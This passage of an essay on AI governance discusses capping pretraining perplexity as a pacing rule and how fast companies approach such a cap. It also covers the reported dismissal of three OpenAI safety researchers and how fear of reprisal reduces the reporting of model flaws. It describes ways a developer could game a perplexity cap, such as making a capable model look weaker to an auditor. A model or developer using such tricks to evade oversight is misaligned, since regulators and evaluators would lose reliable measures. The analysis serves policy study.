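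Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider that problem easy to solve but worry about manipulation. A company might try to make a good model look worse, since lower perplexity would bring it closer to the limit. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while the limit prevents their use. If the limit then failed, or someone stole the methods, progress could catch up very quickly.

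They still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a temporary delay has some value and companies could improve an imperfect standard over time. They would prefer measures that also restrict the computing power or methods used in AI research.

Whoever sets such a limit also has to know how fast companies are approaching it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If companies agreed on a limit 0.05 below their best model's score, they would have more than two years at the old rate to learn how to monitor the models that came next, but less than four months at the new rate. The new rate is uncertain because the data cover only 13 models, but a negotiator who relied on the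 old rate could agree to a limit that companies would reach before inspectors were ready.

Choosing a measure therefore involves a trade-off between how directly it relates to the danger and how easy it is to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research relates closely to the danger people worry about, but the company needed private evidence and a good deal of judgement to apply it. Perplexity is easier to measure but less directly related to that danger. A company could use perplexity to decide when a model needs a full examination, then have people who have seen the results decide whether to continue.

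### Does bad news reach the top?

None of these rules works if the people who see a problem keep quiet. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

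The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

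Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company with valuable and dangerous secrets has to enforce rules about them, and safety staff can break those rules. But a company could also use such rules to punish staff for an unwelcome message. An independent investigator would need to see what the researchers sent, what the rules said, and how OpenAI had treated similar conduct by staff outside safety.

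The effect on colleagues does not depend on the answer, because they act on what they believe might happen to them. Suppose five people notice a serious flaw in a model and each has a 40% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 92%. If a dismissal frightens them and each person's chance falls to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to 41%.

Executives would then hear fewer warnings and might mistake this for good news. If the initial chance of a serious flaw was 20%, silence from the confident staff would reduce it to about 2%, but silence from the frightened staff would reduce it only to 13%. A chief executive who does not know that staff have become afraid to speak will release models that a better-informed one would hold back. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

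Companies can reduce the courage it takes to report a problem. Anthropic has a written policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework and protecting those who do so, and according to Amodei it has begun to work with embedded evaluators. An evaluator whose salary comes from elsewhere has less to lose than an employee by reporting a problem, but still needs the company's goodwill to keep their access. METR's agreement with Anthropic partly addresses this. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published assessment, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether the missing evidence mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule for its own staff, with a written list of what they may tell an evaluator without asking permission.
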